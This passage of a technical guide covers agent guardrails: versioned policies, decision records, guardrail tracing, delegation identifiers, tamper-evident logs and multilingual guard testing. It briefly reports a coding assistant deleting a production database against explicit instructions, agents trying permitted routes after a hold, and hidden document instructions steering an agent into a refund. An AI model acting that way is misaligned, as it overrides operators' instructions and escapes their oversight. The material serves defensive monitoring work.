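
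Finding rules that are too strict takes different evidence from finding rules that are missing. *ActGov* (2026) has a language model revise its policies using records of ordinary tasks for the first and records of successful attacks for the second. Finding missing rules this way depends on having already seen the attacks. *Environment Steering* (2026) instead had people correct the generated policies for ten tasks and used some of the corrected policies as examples for generating the rest. It acknowledges that the resulting policies may still contain both kinds of error.

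Any later change to a policy can bring the errors back. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for agents' permissions, tested revised policies and found four that met its condition for preserving existing behaviour but also allowed harmful sequences of actions. An owner who checks only that the old tasks still work would approve all four.

Policies also need a default for new tools and routes. MAS-Guard blocked unlisted routes in most of its tests, but on one benchmark it had to allow them because the software created agents and routes that the charters did not cover. A system that handles salaries is safer if it blocks each new route until the owner assigns that route to a role, even if this stops some legitimate work. OpenAI recommends keeping the central policy under version control, like code. Doing the same for charters would let an owner find out which version allowed a given email.

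## What must be recorded about each decision

A guardrail's owner can find out which policy version allowed a refund only if the software stored the version when it made the decision. The decision record holds this version and the other facts needed to explain, count or overturn the decision.

Suppose a customer complains about a duplicate charge of $40, and the bank's agent proposes a refund. The ledger shows the second charge and the amount is within the $50 limit, so the exact rule would let the call run. A guard model also checks whether the customer asked for this refund. It gives a probability of 0.62 that the customer did not, and the bank's threshold is 0.50, so the software holds the call. An employee reads the conversation and approves the refund, and the payment goes through. The record might look like this:

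| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and span | Trace 7c1e, span 04 | Which request and operation does this belong to? |
| Agent and role | Agent cs-02, customer service | Which agent proposed the call, and what may it do? |
| Delegating principal | Customer 20417, from the login | On whose authority did the agent act? |
| Target | Refund of $40 on payment 8841 | What was the agent about to do, and to what? |
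| Policy and version | Refund policy, version 12, clause 4 | Which rules applied at that moment? |
| Detector and version | Unrequested-action guard, 3.1 | Which check raised the problem? |
| Score | 0.62 | How likely did the check rate a violation? |
| Threshold | 0.50 | How close was the call to passing? |
| Verdict | Violation | What did the check conclude? |
| Intervention | Hold for approval | What did the software do about it? |
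| Delay | 0.09 seconds for the guard, 4 minutes for approval | How long did the customer wait, and for what? |
| Final outcome | Approved by employee 311, refund paid | What happened in the end? |

The verdict, the intervention and the outcome need separate fields because they can differ. In shadow mode, a guard can find a violation while the software lets the call run. An employee can refuse a held refund or let the request expire, and the payment system can still reject a refund the employee approved.

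With both the score and the threshold, the bank can tell that a threshold of 0.70 would have allowed this refund. If it had stored only the verdict, it would have to run the guard again to find this out, perhaps after the supplier had replaced the model.

When several checks run, the record needs a finding for each one, including checks that passed or timed out. Otherwise, a blank could mean that a check found no problem or that it never ran. If a bank serves customers in several languages, its records also need a field for the language.

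The policy version must point to the exact text the guard used. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber ensures this for its customer-facing agents. Each agent's policy has four lists, covering allowed and blocked intents for users' requests and for the agent's replies. When a team applies a policy, the software copies the lists into a snapshot that later edits can't change. To revise the policy, the team clones it and edits the clone, so "version 12" always refers to the same text.

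### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Records from different suppliers are hard to combine if each supplier uses its own names for the same things. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for software records. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's start and end times and the operation that contains it. The spans of one request form a trace.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to details such as the agent's name and version, the conversation and the model. The eight operations it listed in April 2026 included calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool, but not running a guardrail check. The bank's record therefore had no agreed place for the threshold or the intervention.

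A proposed operation called apply_guardrail would provide one. Its span is a child of the operation it protects, so the trace for the $40 refund might have this structure:

```
invoke_agent customer-service
├─ chat
│  └─ apply_guardrail    (input filter: allow)
└─ execute_tool refund
   ├─ apply_guardrail    (refund rule: allow)
   └─ apply_guardrail    (guard model: hold)
```

An investigator who starts from the refund's span can find every check on the refund directly below it. But that span exists even if the guardrail stops the payment, so a report that counts refund spans would include refunds that the bank never paid.

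The name apply_guardrail could still change because the April conventions had the status "Development". NVIDIA's *Span Reference* still described them as under active development in November 2026. Older software also keeps its previous names by default, and developers have to opt in to the latest ones, so two of the bank's applications could use different names for the same fact.

### What Microsoft and NVIDIA already record

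Microsoft has a Python library that follows the proposed structure. The developer opens a guardrail span inside the operation and specifies the guardrail's name and its target, such as the input to a model. The library adds each finding as a separate event with a category, a severity and a score. It then records the decision and, optionally, a reason. Microsoft's example contains a high-severity hate-speech finding with a score of 0.95 and a decision to deny the request. The example includes no threshold or policy version, so a bank that copied it would need to add both.

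NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses its own span names. A request span contains one span for each rail (NVIDIA's term for a check), and each rail span contains the actions the rail ran and any model calls. The default engine rebuilds these spans from a log after the request ends, while the newer, experimental engine creates them as the request runs.

Several details of the newer engine could mislead an auditor:

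- It marks a rail that blocked a request but leaves the mark unset when a rail passes. A query for failed checks must therefore look at the span's error status as well.
- It stores the reason for a block only if the developer has switched on the capture of message content, which is off by default.
- A developer can run the rails without calling the main model, but the synchronous version of this function produces no spans at all.

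The bank should test its records as well as its guardrails. It can send a message it knows the guardrail will block, then check that the trace contains the block, the reason and the policy version.

### On whose authority an agent acted

The delegating principal is the person or service that gave an agent a permission. If nobody recorded the principal, it is hard to work out afterwards, because a trace links operations that caused one another and the agent can use the same permission across many traces.

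Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, give the example of an agent that reads two documents, searches a Slack channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. Each of these five actions has its own trace. An investigator could count one task by grouping the actions by time, two by tool or five by trace. The logs would not show which grouping matches the permissions people gave.

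The paper also includes a general proof. If no field in the log depends on the delegation, moving an action from one delegation to another leaves the log unchanged, so nobody can recover the right assignment from the log alone. The accompanying example does not work, because its groupings by trace and by tool are identical, but the proof does not depend on the example.

Their solution is a gateway between the agents and their tools:

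1. The gateway creates an identifier for each delegation and ties it to an authenticated person or service.
2. It attaches the identifier to every tool call. If an agent hands work to another agent, the new delegation includes a link to its parent.
3. It translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs: read, write, share and invoke.
4. If a call arrives without a delegation, it records the call as "unbound" instead of leaving the field empty.

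In the salary example, an investigator could then follow one identifier and its descendants to find everything the planner, the database agent and the email agent did for the manager. The agents cannot choose the identifier themselves, so an agent under an attacker's control cannot use a false one to blame another user.

Mishra and Sharad tested the usual alternatives on synthetic data with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. Grouping by trace recovered a median of only 6% of a delegation's actions when agents worked with several tools in parallel, and 4% when agents often retried failed steps. It recovered all of them in a test with cooperating agents, where each delegation happened to produce one connected trace. Grouping by time recovered a much larger share, but this measure does not penalize wrongly including actions from other delegations.

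The gateway's own perfect score is not an experimental finding, because the correct answers came from identifiers it had assigned. Its overhead is more informative. In a small deployment with about 70,000 events, the identifiers and related fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes and added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

The gateway can't record an action that bypasses it. Its records also show whose authority an agent used, but not whether that person wanted the action. If a hidden instruction in a document leads the agent to issue a refund, the record will still name the customer, because the agent acted under that customer's login.

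### Reconstructing decisions from vendors' logs

A pilot study suggests that ordinary logs often omit the facts that matter most in an investigation. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) took one worked example in each of six formats, from suppliers such as AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic, and tested whether a program could recover seven facts about the agent's decision.

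| Fact | Fully recoverable | Partly | Not recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The inputs | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Who operated the agent | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| What the agent was authorised to do | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The state of the system afterwards | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The policy behind the decision | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The model's reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The formats scored between 42.9% and 85.7%, with each partly recoverable fact counted as half. The policy was recoverable only where someone had recorded it explicitly. In the AWS example, a guardrail step included the name "refund-policy-v3", which was enough for the program to connect the policy to the action.

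These scores are a poor basis for choosing a supplier. Each format had only one example, written by hand to demonstrate Solozobov's program, and Solozobov alone classified the results. A live system could record more than its example, or less if it removed sensitive data.

The pattern is still plausible, and it matches a real incident. In July 2025 a coding assistant on the software platform Replit deleted a production database against explicit instructions. Solozobov applied the same program to the public account, and the program recovered the deletion and the operator, but not the policy or the authorisation. The bank can easily avoid this gap, because its software already has the policy version and the customer's identity when it checks a refund.

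### Searching traces for missing guardrails

Records can also show where a check should have run but didn't. Traccia, a commercial monitoring platform, searches OpenTelemetry traces for evidence of guardrails and sorts it into three confidence tiers. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe them:

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The developer labelled the span as a guardrail | A span named "pii_scanner" |
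| B | The model's supplier reported a safety intervention | A reply that ended because of a content filter |
| C | A tool's error message contains a telling keyword | An error that mentions a blocked request |

When a request ends, the software uses the trace to identify what the agent did, such as calling a model or using tools. It then lists the guardrails expected for those activities but missing from the trace. For example, if the bank's agent issued a refund but the trace contained only an input filter, the software could report that the tool call had no check.

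This search is useful because a forgotten guardrail produces no error. But a check that ran without leaving a span, as with NVIDIA's synchronous function, would look like a missing one. The search can also mistake other text for a guardrail. In tier C, the message "card blocked by issuer" might count as one, although it concerns the customer's card. Naik and colleagues, who built the product, report no figures for how often the search is right.

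Their account of blocking also shows why a record needs both the intended intervention and what actually happened. Traccia can label a finding "block", but the component that assigns this label examines spans after they have finished, too late to stop anything. Guardrails in the application's own code can reject a request before it reaches the model. Naik and colleagues describe the platform as mostly "observe and alert" and list active blocking by its policies as future work.

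### Records from a live system

For every interaction in production, Uber's Persona Guardrail records the decision, the agent, whether the guardrail checked the request or the reply, the policy version, the latency and the final outcome. Pal and colleagues do not list a score or a threshold. The guard outputs a single token, allow or block, so a score would have to come from the token's probability.

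The team monitors the share of interactions each agent's guardrail allows and blocks, along with delays, availability and the number of prompts that exceed the length limit. About 2.1% of production prompts exceed it, and the software rejects them before the guard model runs. These rejections need their own label, because if the bank counted them as policy violations, a change in the length limit would look like a change in customers' behaviour.

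A guardrail's block rate doesn't measure how often it makes mistakes. If the bank's guardrail blocks 500 of 10,000 messages, the block rate is 5% whether all 500 break the policy or none does. The rate also doesn't show how many of the other 9,500 messages break the policy. A sudden rise to 10% could come from an attack, a new product that customers ask about or a faulty policy update. Such a rise is a reason to read some of the blocked messages, but estimating the error rate requires independently labelled cases.

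The final outcome of a held call is a partial substitute. The employee's approval of the $40 refund suggests that the guard was wrong to flag it. If employees approve 95% of the refunds that this guard holds, its threshold is probably too low, unless they are approving out of habit. But these outcomes can't be used to find violations the guard missed, because no employee reviewed the refunds that ran without a hold.

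### Trying a new policy in shadow mode

Shadow mode lets a team compare a new policy with the current one on live traffic before it affects anyone. At Uber, a new version goes through these steps:

1. The team tests it on curated cases, attacks and past production traffic. It keeps the cases that prompted the change out of the test.
2. If the version meets set limits for security, wrong blocks, reliability and delay, a person reviews it.
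3. The new version judges a sample of live interactions in shadow mode.
4. The team studies the cases where the two versions disagree.
5. The new version takes effect for a limited share of traffic, then for all of it. If it causes problems, the software restores the old snapshot.

For each interaction in the third step, the record needs both policy versions, both verdicts and a note of which one the software enforced. Suppose the bank tests version 13 of its refund policy on 10,000 calls:

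| | Version 13 allows | Version 13 holds |
|---|---|---|
| Version 12 allows | 9,700 | 80 |
| Version 12 holds | 20 | 200 |

Version 13 would hold 280 calls instead of 220, so the bank can estimate the extra work. The 100 disagreements are the best cases to read first, but the table does not show which version is right about them. Both versions could also be wrong about some of the 9,700 calls they both allowed. For this reason, Pal and colleagues warn against treating the active policy as the correct answer.

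Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened after a new hold or refusal. An agent that receives an error message may try a permitted route instead, as some agents in Hong and colleagues' experiments appear to have done. A customer may rephrase the request or give up. The limited rollout in the fifth step is the first chance to observe these reactions.

### How much content to keep

None of the fields in the bank's record contains the conversation. The strongest reason to store it is that nobody can tell whether the guard's decision was right without reading the conversation. The bank would also need old conversations to test a new policy on them or to check whether a newly discovered attack had worked before.

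Message content can help a team improve a policy. In Uber's tests, the team read the messages that an early policy had wrongly allowed or blocked, then reworded the list of permitted intents. The revised policy detected 93.5% of requests outside the agent's job, up from 83.3%, while wrong blocks stayed at about 3.6%. The test included the messages that the team had studied, so the gain on new messages may be smaller.

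The argument against recording the text of conversations is that conversations with a bank contain names, account numbers and sometimes details of illness or debt. A log of replies that a personal-data detector blocked would collect the same data the detector was meant to protect. Anyone who worked with the log or broke into it could read about Jane Doe's account, even though the guardrail had kept that information from another customer.

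OpenTelemetry, Microsoft and NVIDIA all record message content only if a developer switches this on. NVIDIA's older engine also records simple parameters of each action as separate fields, and its list of fields does not tie them to the content setting. If the bank passes an account number to an action, the number could therefore end up in the trace even with content capture off. A written reason for a block can also repeat what the customer wrote, so it is safer to record a clause number.

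Uber's routine metrics contain identifiers and totals but no messages. When the company keeps messages for debugging or to improve a policy, it stores only a sample, removes or reduces sensitive data, limits access and deletes the messages after a set time.

**Redaction** replaces sensitive text with a marker before storage. Traccia can search for patterns such as email addresses and replace them before any data leaves the application. Pattern matching misses unusual forms, such as an account number spelled out in words. Redaction also destroys evidence, because an investigator who finds only "[REDACTED]" cannot tell whether the detector had found an account number or an order number. Numbered markers, such as "[ACCOUNT 1]" and "[ACCOUNT 2]", at least show whether two passages refer to the same account.

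**Hashing** converts a text into a short fingerprint. Traccia uses SHA-256, a standard method that gives the same fingerprint for the same text and a completely different one if a single character changes. If a customer later produces a copy of a conversation, the bank can hash it to check whether it matches the one the guard judged. The record must specify whether the software hashed the text before or after redaction, or the comparison will fail.

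A fingerprint does not hide short values well. There are only 100 million eight-digit account numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash all of them within minutes and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key does not leak.

**Sampling** keeps the content of only some interactions. A purely random sample wastes space on ordinary messages. If 0.04% of a million messages are violations, a 1% sample will contain about four of the 400. The bank would do better to keep the content of every held or blocked call and a small random share of the rest. It should record the sampling rate for each group so analysts can weight the cases.

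Some programs decide whether to keep a span when it starts, a choice called sampling. OpenTelemetry therefore specifies that software should supply a few facts at that point, such as the operation and the model. The guardrail's verdict is not yet available, so such a program could discard the trace of a blocked refund. The bank should either sample after the request ends or store decision records separately from sampled traces.

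### Logs that reveal tampering

A record is weak evidence if the person under investigation could have edited it. A hash chain makes edits detectable by including each record's fingerprint in the calculation of the next:

h(n) = SHA-256(record n, h(n − 1))

If someone changes record 500 from "hold" to "allow", its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint from record 500 onwards, or delete the most recent records. The bank can guard against this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor, who can then check that the log still produces the same fingerprint.

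An integrity hash protects an exported file only if the hash is signed or a copy is kept where someone editing the file can't reach it. Otherwise, anyone who edits the file can calculate a new hash. Naik and colleagues describe Traccia's exported evidence as tamper-proof because each file has an integrity hash, which is too strong a claim if the unsigned hash is stored only with the file. Even a perfect hash chain shows only that a record has not changed since the software wrote it, so it would preserve a false customer ID supplied by the agent.

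The bank can keep a chained log and still meet its duty to delete personal data by storing conversations separately and putting only their keyed fingerprints in the chain. Removing a record from the chain would break it, but the bank can delete a separately stored conversation on schedule and still verify the rest of the log.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

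An agent that only refunds duplicate charges is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that assesses customers for loans would. Naik and colleagues use a loan assistant as their example, and Traccia can tag its records with the relevant articles of the Act. The tags help an auditor find the evidence but do not establish that the bank complies. Traccia deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the billing plan, so a bank would have to make sure its plan keeps the required logs long enough.

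## Comparing decisions across languages

Suppose a customer writes to the bank in Farsi about a duplicate charge of $40. The bank's refund policy is in English, and the guard model that checks the agent's reply may reason in either language. To find out whether Farsi speakers get the same decisions as English speakers, the bank has to keep three languages apart:

- **The user's language** is that of the message and usually of the reply. A guard may misread an idiom in it.
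- **The policy's language** is that of the written rules. A guard may apply a translated clause more strictly than the original.
- **The guard's reasoning language** is the one it works in before it gives a verdict. If it reasons in English about a Farsi message, the verdict depends on how well it translates.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) changes only the language of the user's request and keeps the agent's tool call and history the same. If more than one of these changed at once, a different verdict from the guard could be due to any of them. The paper also tests English paraphrases, because rewording a request can change a verdict even within one language.

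### Mozilla.ai's English and Farsi experiment

Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* varied both the user's language and the policy's. The setting was advice to asylum seekers, where a wrong answer can be dangerous. For example, a reply that tells a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy looks harmless under a general safety policy. The experiment had four steps:

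1. The team wrote 30 questions in English and had a person check their Farsi translations, which made 60 scenarios.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered all 60, giving 180 answers.
3. Three guards judged each answer twice, once under an English policy and once under a Farsi policy with the same meaning.
4. One of the authors, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience of refugee research, scored the answers by hand.

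The guards were FlowJudge (which scores from 1 to 5), Glider (0 to 4) and GPT-5-nano (which returned only pass or fail). The table shows how many of each model's 60 answers got a different result when only the policy's language changed. For FlowJudge and Glider, the team counted a result as different if the scores were at least two points apart.

| Guard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small |
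|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| FlowJudge | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano, average of three runs | 6 | 8 | 13 |

Glider's scores under the English and Farsi policies differed by two or more points for 43% of the answers. It was usually stricter under the Farsi policy. Its average score for Mistral Small's English answers fell from 2.46 under the English policy to 1.26 under the Farsi policy, while the human average was 3.30. But Glider and FlowJudge ran only once under each policy, so some of the difference may be random. Running Glider twice under the English policy would have shown how much.

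GPT-5-nano failed five of Gemini's 60 answers under the English policy and five under the Farsi one, but an average of six verdicts changed between the two. A bank that compared only the number of failures would find no difference, even though the two policies would block different customers' answers.

The guards' explanations were also less reliable in Farsi. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that did not appear in it, and assumed that a user was Syrian when the question mentioned no nationality. GPT-5-nano sometimes did not distinguish a Farsi question from the answer. In one case, a user in Croatia said the authorities wanted access to their phone and mentioned buying a new one. The guard failed the answer for describing ways to evade law enforcement.

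### Stable scores can be lenient scores

FlowJudge had the fewest large changes, three in 180 answers, but this is weak evidence of consistent judgment because its scores were mostly high. Its averages were all between 4.16 and 4.96 out of 5. A two-point change requires at least one score of 3 or lower, which FlowJudge seldom gave.

The human scores suggest that FlowJudge missed real differences between the English and Farsi answers. The annotator gave Mistral Small's English answers an average of 4.10 and its Farsi answers 3.55. FlowJudge's average, taken over both policies, rose from 4.53 to 4.74. If the annotator was right, FlowJudge's scores were 0.43 points too high in English and 1.18 points too high in Farsi. Only one annotator scored the answers, so how much another Farsi speaker would have disagreed is unknown.

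The team recommended adding examples in each language to the policy, along with an instruction that the policy's language should not affect the score, but had not yet tested either change. It also found that the guards confirmed factual claims they could not check. When an Iranian in Milan asked how long they had to appeal a rejected asylum claim, the models' answers ranged from about 15 to 30 days, and FlowJudge rated an answer fully compliant.

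Mozilla.ai's follow-up, *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), gave judges tools such as web search. At a conference session in June 2026, 35 participants chose scenarios and policies and compared judges with and without tools. The two kinds of judge reached the same verdict 90% of the time, though this does not show that the verdicts were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used its tools about four times per run, while GPT-5 Nano rarely used them. Searching raised one score by confirming an answer's claims and lowered another by finding an error. The follow-up reports no separate results for Farsi, but the team plans further tests in English–Farsi and English–Spanish pairs.

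### African languages and the F1 score

Larger studies usually report F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a guard judges 50 violations and 50 permissible messages in each of two languages. In English, it catches 40 violations and wrongly flags 10 permissible messages, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. In Farsi, it catches all 50 violations but wrongly flags 25 permissible messages. Precision is 0.67 and recall is 1, so F1 is again 0.8, but the guard wrongly flags 50% of permissible messages in Farsi, compared with 20% in English.

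In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) measured the F1 of 15 models in ten African languages. They started from questions that health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules, and other models wrote one dialogue that followed the rules and one that broke them. The team translated the rules and dialogues with Google Translate. Removing poor translations left 2,307 test cases in the African languages. The table gives F1 out of 100 for seven of the models.

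| Model | All in English | African-language dialogue, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1, 671B | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

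PolyGuard, a guard model trained for many languages, is the only one here whose score does not drop outside English, because it does poorly in every language, including English. If half the dialogues are violations, as the design implies, a guard that flagged everything would score about 67. The best models lose 15 to 20 points outside English and still score much higher than PolyGuard.

The last two columns differ only in the policy's language. Eleven of the 15 models did better with the English policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard lost almost 30 points when the policy was in an African language, while DynaGuard gained nearly eight. A bank should therefore test its own guard before translating its policy.

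Some of the loss may come from the translations. Before the team removed the worst translations, the Igbo dialogues averaged 92% on an automatic quality score, but the Igbo policies averaged only 43%. Only 39 Nyanja test cases remained after the removal. Native speakers helped set the minimum quality, but only for four languages, with one speaker and 20 samples for each.

Supporting many languages does not guarantee accuracy. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) gives the reported coverage as 17 languages for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard, but notes that multilingual safety data relies heavily on machine translation from English.

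### Rules that differ between countries

Translated test cases cannot show whether a guard applies a rule that exists only in one country. For *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) took rules from 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines and created test cases directly in the language of each source. The test covers 13 language settings, counting French and Canadian French separately. Five language models labelled each case, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed.

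The simplest questions break a rule fairly openly. Refined questions frame that violation as a professional or bureaucratic request. The table gives recall, with the false positive rate in brackets.

| Guard | Simple questions | Refined questions | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 1% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 1% (0%) |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 34% (3%) | 3% (1%) | 5% (0%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 94% (27%) | 72% (0%) | 44% (0%) |
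| BabelGuard, 7B | 99% (6%) | 97% (19%) | 49% (0%) |

The team trained its own guard, BabelGuard, on the same rules and on questions made from the same templates. BabelGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard also received the relevant rule with each case, while the fixed filters did not. Many rules concern matters such as human oversight or product certification, which the filters' categories did not cover. The filters' low recall is therefore mostly evidence of the mismatch between categories and policies described earlier, not of weakness in any particular language.

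BabelSafe also can't isolate the effect of language, because the rules differ between languages. The Chinese part has 157 rules and the Turkish part has 10. A guard could score lower in Chinese because its rules are harder. The labels are least certain for responses, where individual human annotators agreed with them only 73% of the time.

### A vendor's scores by language

Wang and Li compared their OpenGuardrails model with other guards on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts. These are some of the F1 scores they report:

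| Guard | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Average over all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 43.9 |
| NemoGuard, 8B | 95.4 | 77.4 | 21.1 | 34.9 | 42.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| PolyGuard, 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B, strict | 91.5 | 90.5 | 88.2 | 75.2 | 84.8 |
| OpenGuardrails | 90.5 | 96.2 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 97.3 |

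NemoGuard has the best English score and one of the worst Arabic scores, so a buyer who tested only in English might choose it for Arabic speakers. An overall average can also hide a gap like this if most of the test is in English.

OpenGuardrails' own scores need independent confirmation. OpenGuardrails scores higher in every other listed language than in English, which is unusual, and Wang and Li do not explain why. Their table also lists one version of Qwen3Guard twice, with different scores for four languages. Zhao and colleagues tested guards on RTP-LX and reported 96 for PolyGuard and 64 for Llama Guard 3, while Wang and Li's table gives 80.9 and 46.6. The two teams may have used different prompts or settings, so a bank shouldn't compare scores across the two papers.

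### Separating the causes of failure

A model may give more harmful answers in Swahili than in English because it is weak at refusing, because the translation changed the request, or because the request depends on a concept that doesn't carry over into Swahili. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time.

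They gave 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations, which were 16 models under various settings for randomness. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, for about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was safe. The study measured the models' own refusals, but the same method could analyse the verdicts of a separate guard. Its formula is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

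where σ is the logistic function and the other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's general ability to respond safely |
| δ | The change in that ability in this language |
| β | The prompt's difficulty in English |
| γ | The difficulty this language adds to every prompt |
| τ | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

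Suppose α is 1, θ is 1.2 and β is −1. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the total is 2.2 and the chance of a safe answer is 90%. In Swahili, if δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.3, the total for a typical prompt is 1.7 and the chance is 85%. If τ is 1.5 for one Swahili prompt, its total falls to 0.2 and its chance to 55%. The overall effect of Swahili cannot explain that further drop, so the prompt needs a closer look.

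To distinguish γ from τ, the method assumes that τ is near zero for most prompts. It also uses as reference points 40 prompts that behave similarly in every language.

People have to determine what is wrong with a prompt that the formula flags as suspicious. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. Among the 50 with the most extreme τ, they found six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". But across all prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

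The native speakers also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ. In 12 of them, they found either a concept foreign to the culture, such as an American social security number, or a change in how threatening the request sounded. They found no explanation for the other 18. Concepts that don't carry over are therefore a plausible cause of extreme τ for some prompts, but this evidence doesn't establish them as a general cause.

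The failure rate was highest in English in 22 of the 61 configurations. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the other languages explained only about 2% of Grok's answers. A bank should therefore measure errors in English too, rather than treat the English results as correct.

### When agents act differently

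An agent's actions can change with the user's language even when its final answer does not. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) gave eight models the same tasks in 41 languages and recorded which tools they chose. The software never ran the tools, so the study measures the models' choices, not their effects.

A model may choose differently even when it gets the same task twice in one language. The researchers therefore ran each task twice and calculated

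retention = agreement between languages / agreement within one language

For Llama 4 Maverick, agreement was about 0.64 between languages and 0.90 within one, so retention, the ratio of the two, was about 71%. With random sampling switched off, retention was between 71% and 73% for four large models. With some randomness, it rose to between 79% and 92%, mainly because the models became less consistent within each language, so the higher figures do not mean that language mattered less.

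Even the 71% figure overstates the models' consistency, because two runs of unrelated tasks agree more than half the time by chance. Correcting for this reduces retention to roughly a fifth of the original figure. A bank that tests a rule about the order of an agent's steps only on English conversations can't assume the rule will work in Farsi. The exact rule for refunds is safer because it checks the payment and the amount regardless of the steps the agent took.

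Much of the difference came from translation. The agents often chose a translation tool first, and about 99% of the characters in their reasoning were basic Latin, even when the task was in an Indian script. Two models that were told to reason in the task's language did so in fewer than 1% of the runs with non-Latin scripts. If guards built on similar models behave the same way, a bank cannot control the reasoning language by adding an instruction to the prompt.

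The study also found that in 76% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, the software could not read the actions because the model had named its tools in ordinary prose. The simplest similarity measure treated two empty records as identical, so this model appeared to be the most consistent. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised its measured accuracy 26-fold, although its accuracy on readable answers barely changed. The same fault could mislead any monitoring system, so a guard's unreadable verdicts need to be counted separately from its readable ones in each language.

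### What to record and test

The bank needs a few language fields in its decision record. For the Farsi refund, they might be:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Message language and script | Farsi, Arabic script, detector confidence 0.97 |
| Reply language | Farsi |
| Language of text from tools | English |
| Policy language and version | English, version 12 |
| Reasoning language | English, detected from the guard's output |
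| Translation | None |
| Verdict readable | Yes |

If a message mixes languages, the record should list them all. It should also include the script, as in the earlier case of Telugu written in Latin letters. If the guard does not write out its reasoning, the reasoning language is "unknown". If the bank translates a message, the record should name the translation software and its version, because an update could change verdicts.

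Text from tools needs its own field because it can change an agent's response even if the user's language stays the same. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models on harmful English requests with web pages in English or another language. Refusals made up 49.1% of closed models' safe responses with English pages and 43.2% with translated ones. In 9.0% of the translated cases, the response mentioned trouble with the language. Some responses may be safe only because the model couldn't use the page, and a better model might give a harmful answer.

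**Paired test cases** are messages with the same meaning in two languages, along with the same ledger entries and the same proposed action. Bilingual staff should write some originals in Farsi and some in English, because tests translated from English will miss expressions that exist only in Farsi. The bank should run each pair under one policy, then run it again with only the policy's language changed. It should also repeat each run and include an English paraphrase, to measure how often verdicts change for reasons other than language. The report should count changes in each direction, since five new blocks and five new approvals would leave the total number of blocks the same.

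Measuring **error rates by language** requires people who know the language to label real messages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that language models show promise as judges, but that humans still need to review subtle harms. In that exercise, safeguards outside English were slightly weaker overall. They were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest against violations of intellectual property, so a single error rate for each language can hide differences between kinds of harm.

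### How many labelled messages it takes

Small differences between languages require large samples. Suppose the bank wants to detect whether the false positive rate is 1% in English and 2% in Farsi. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. The standard approximation for the number of permissible messages in each language is

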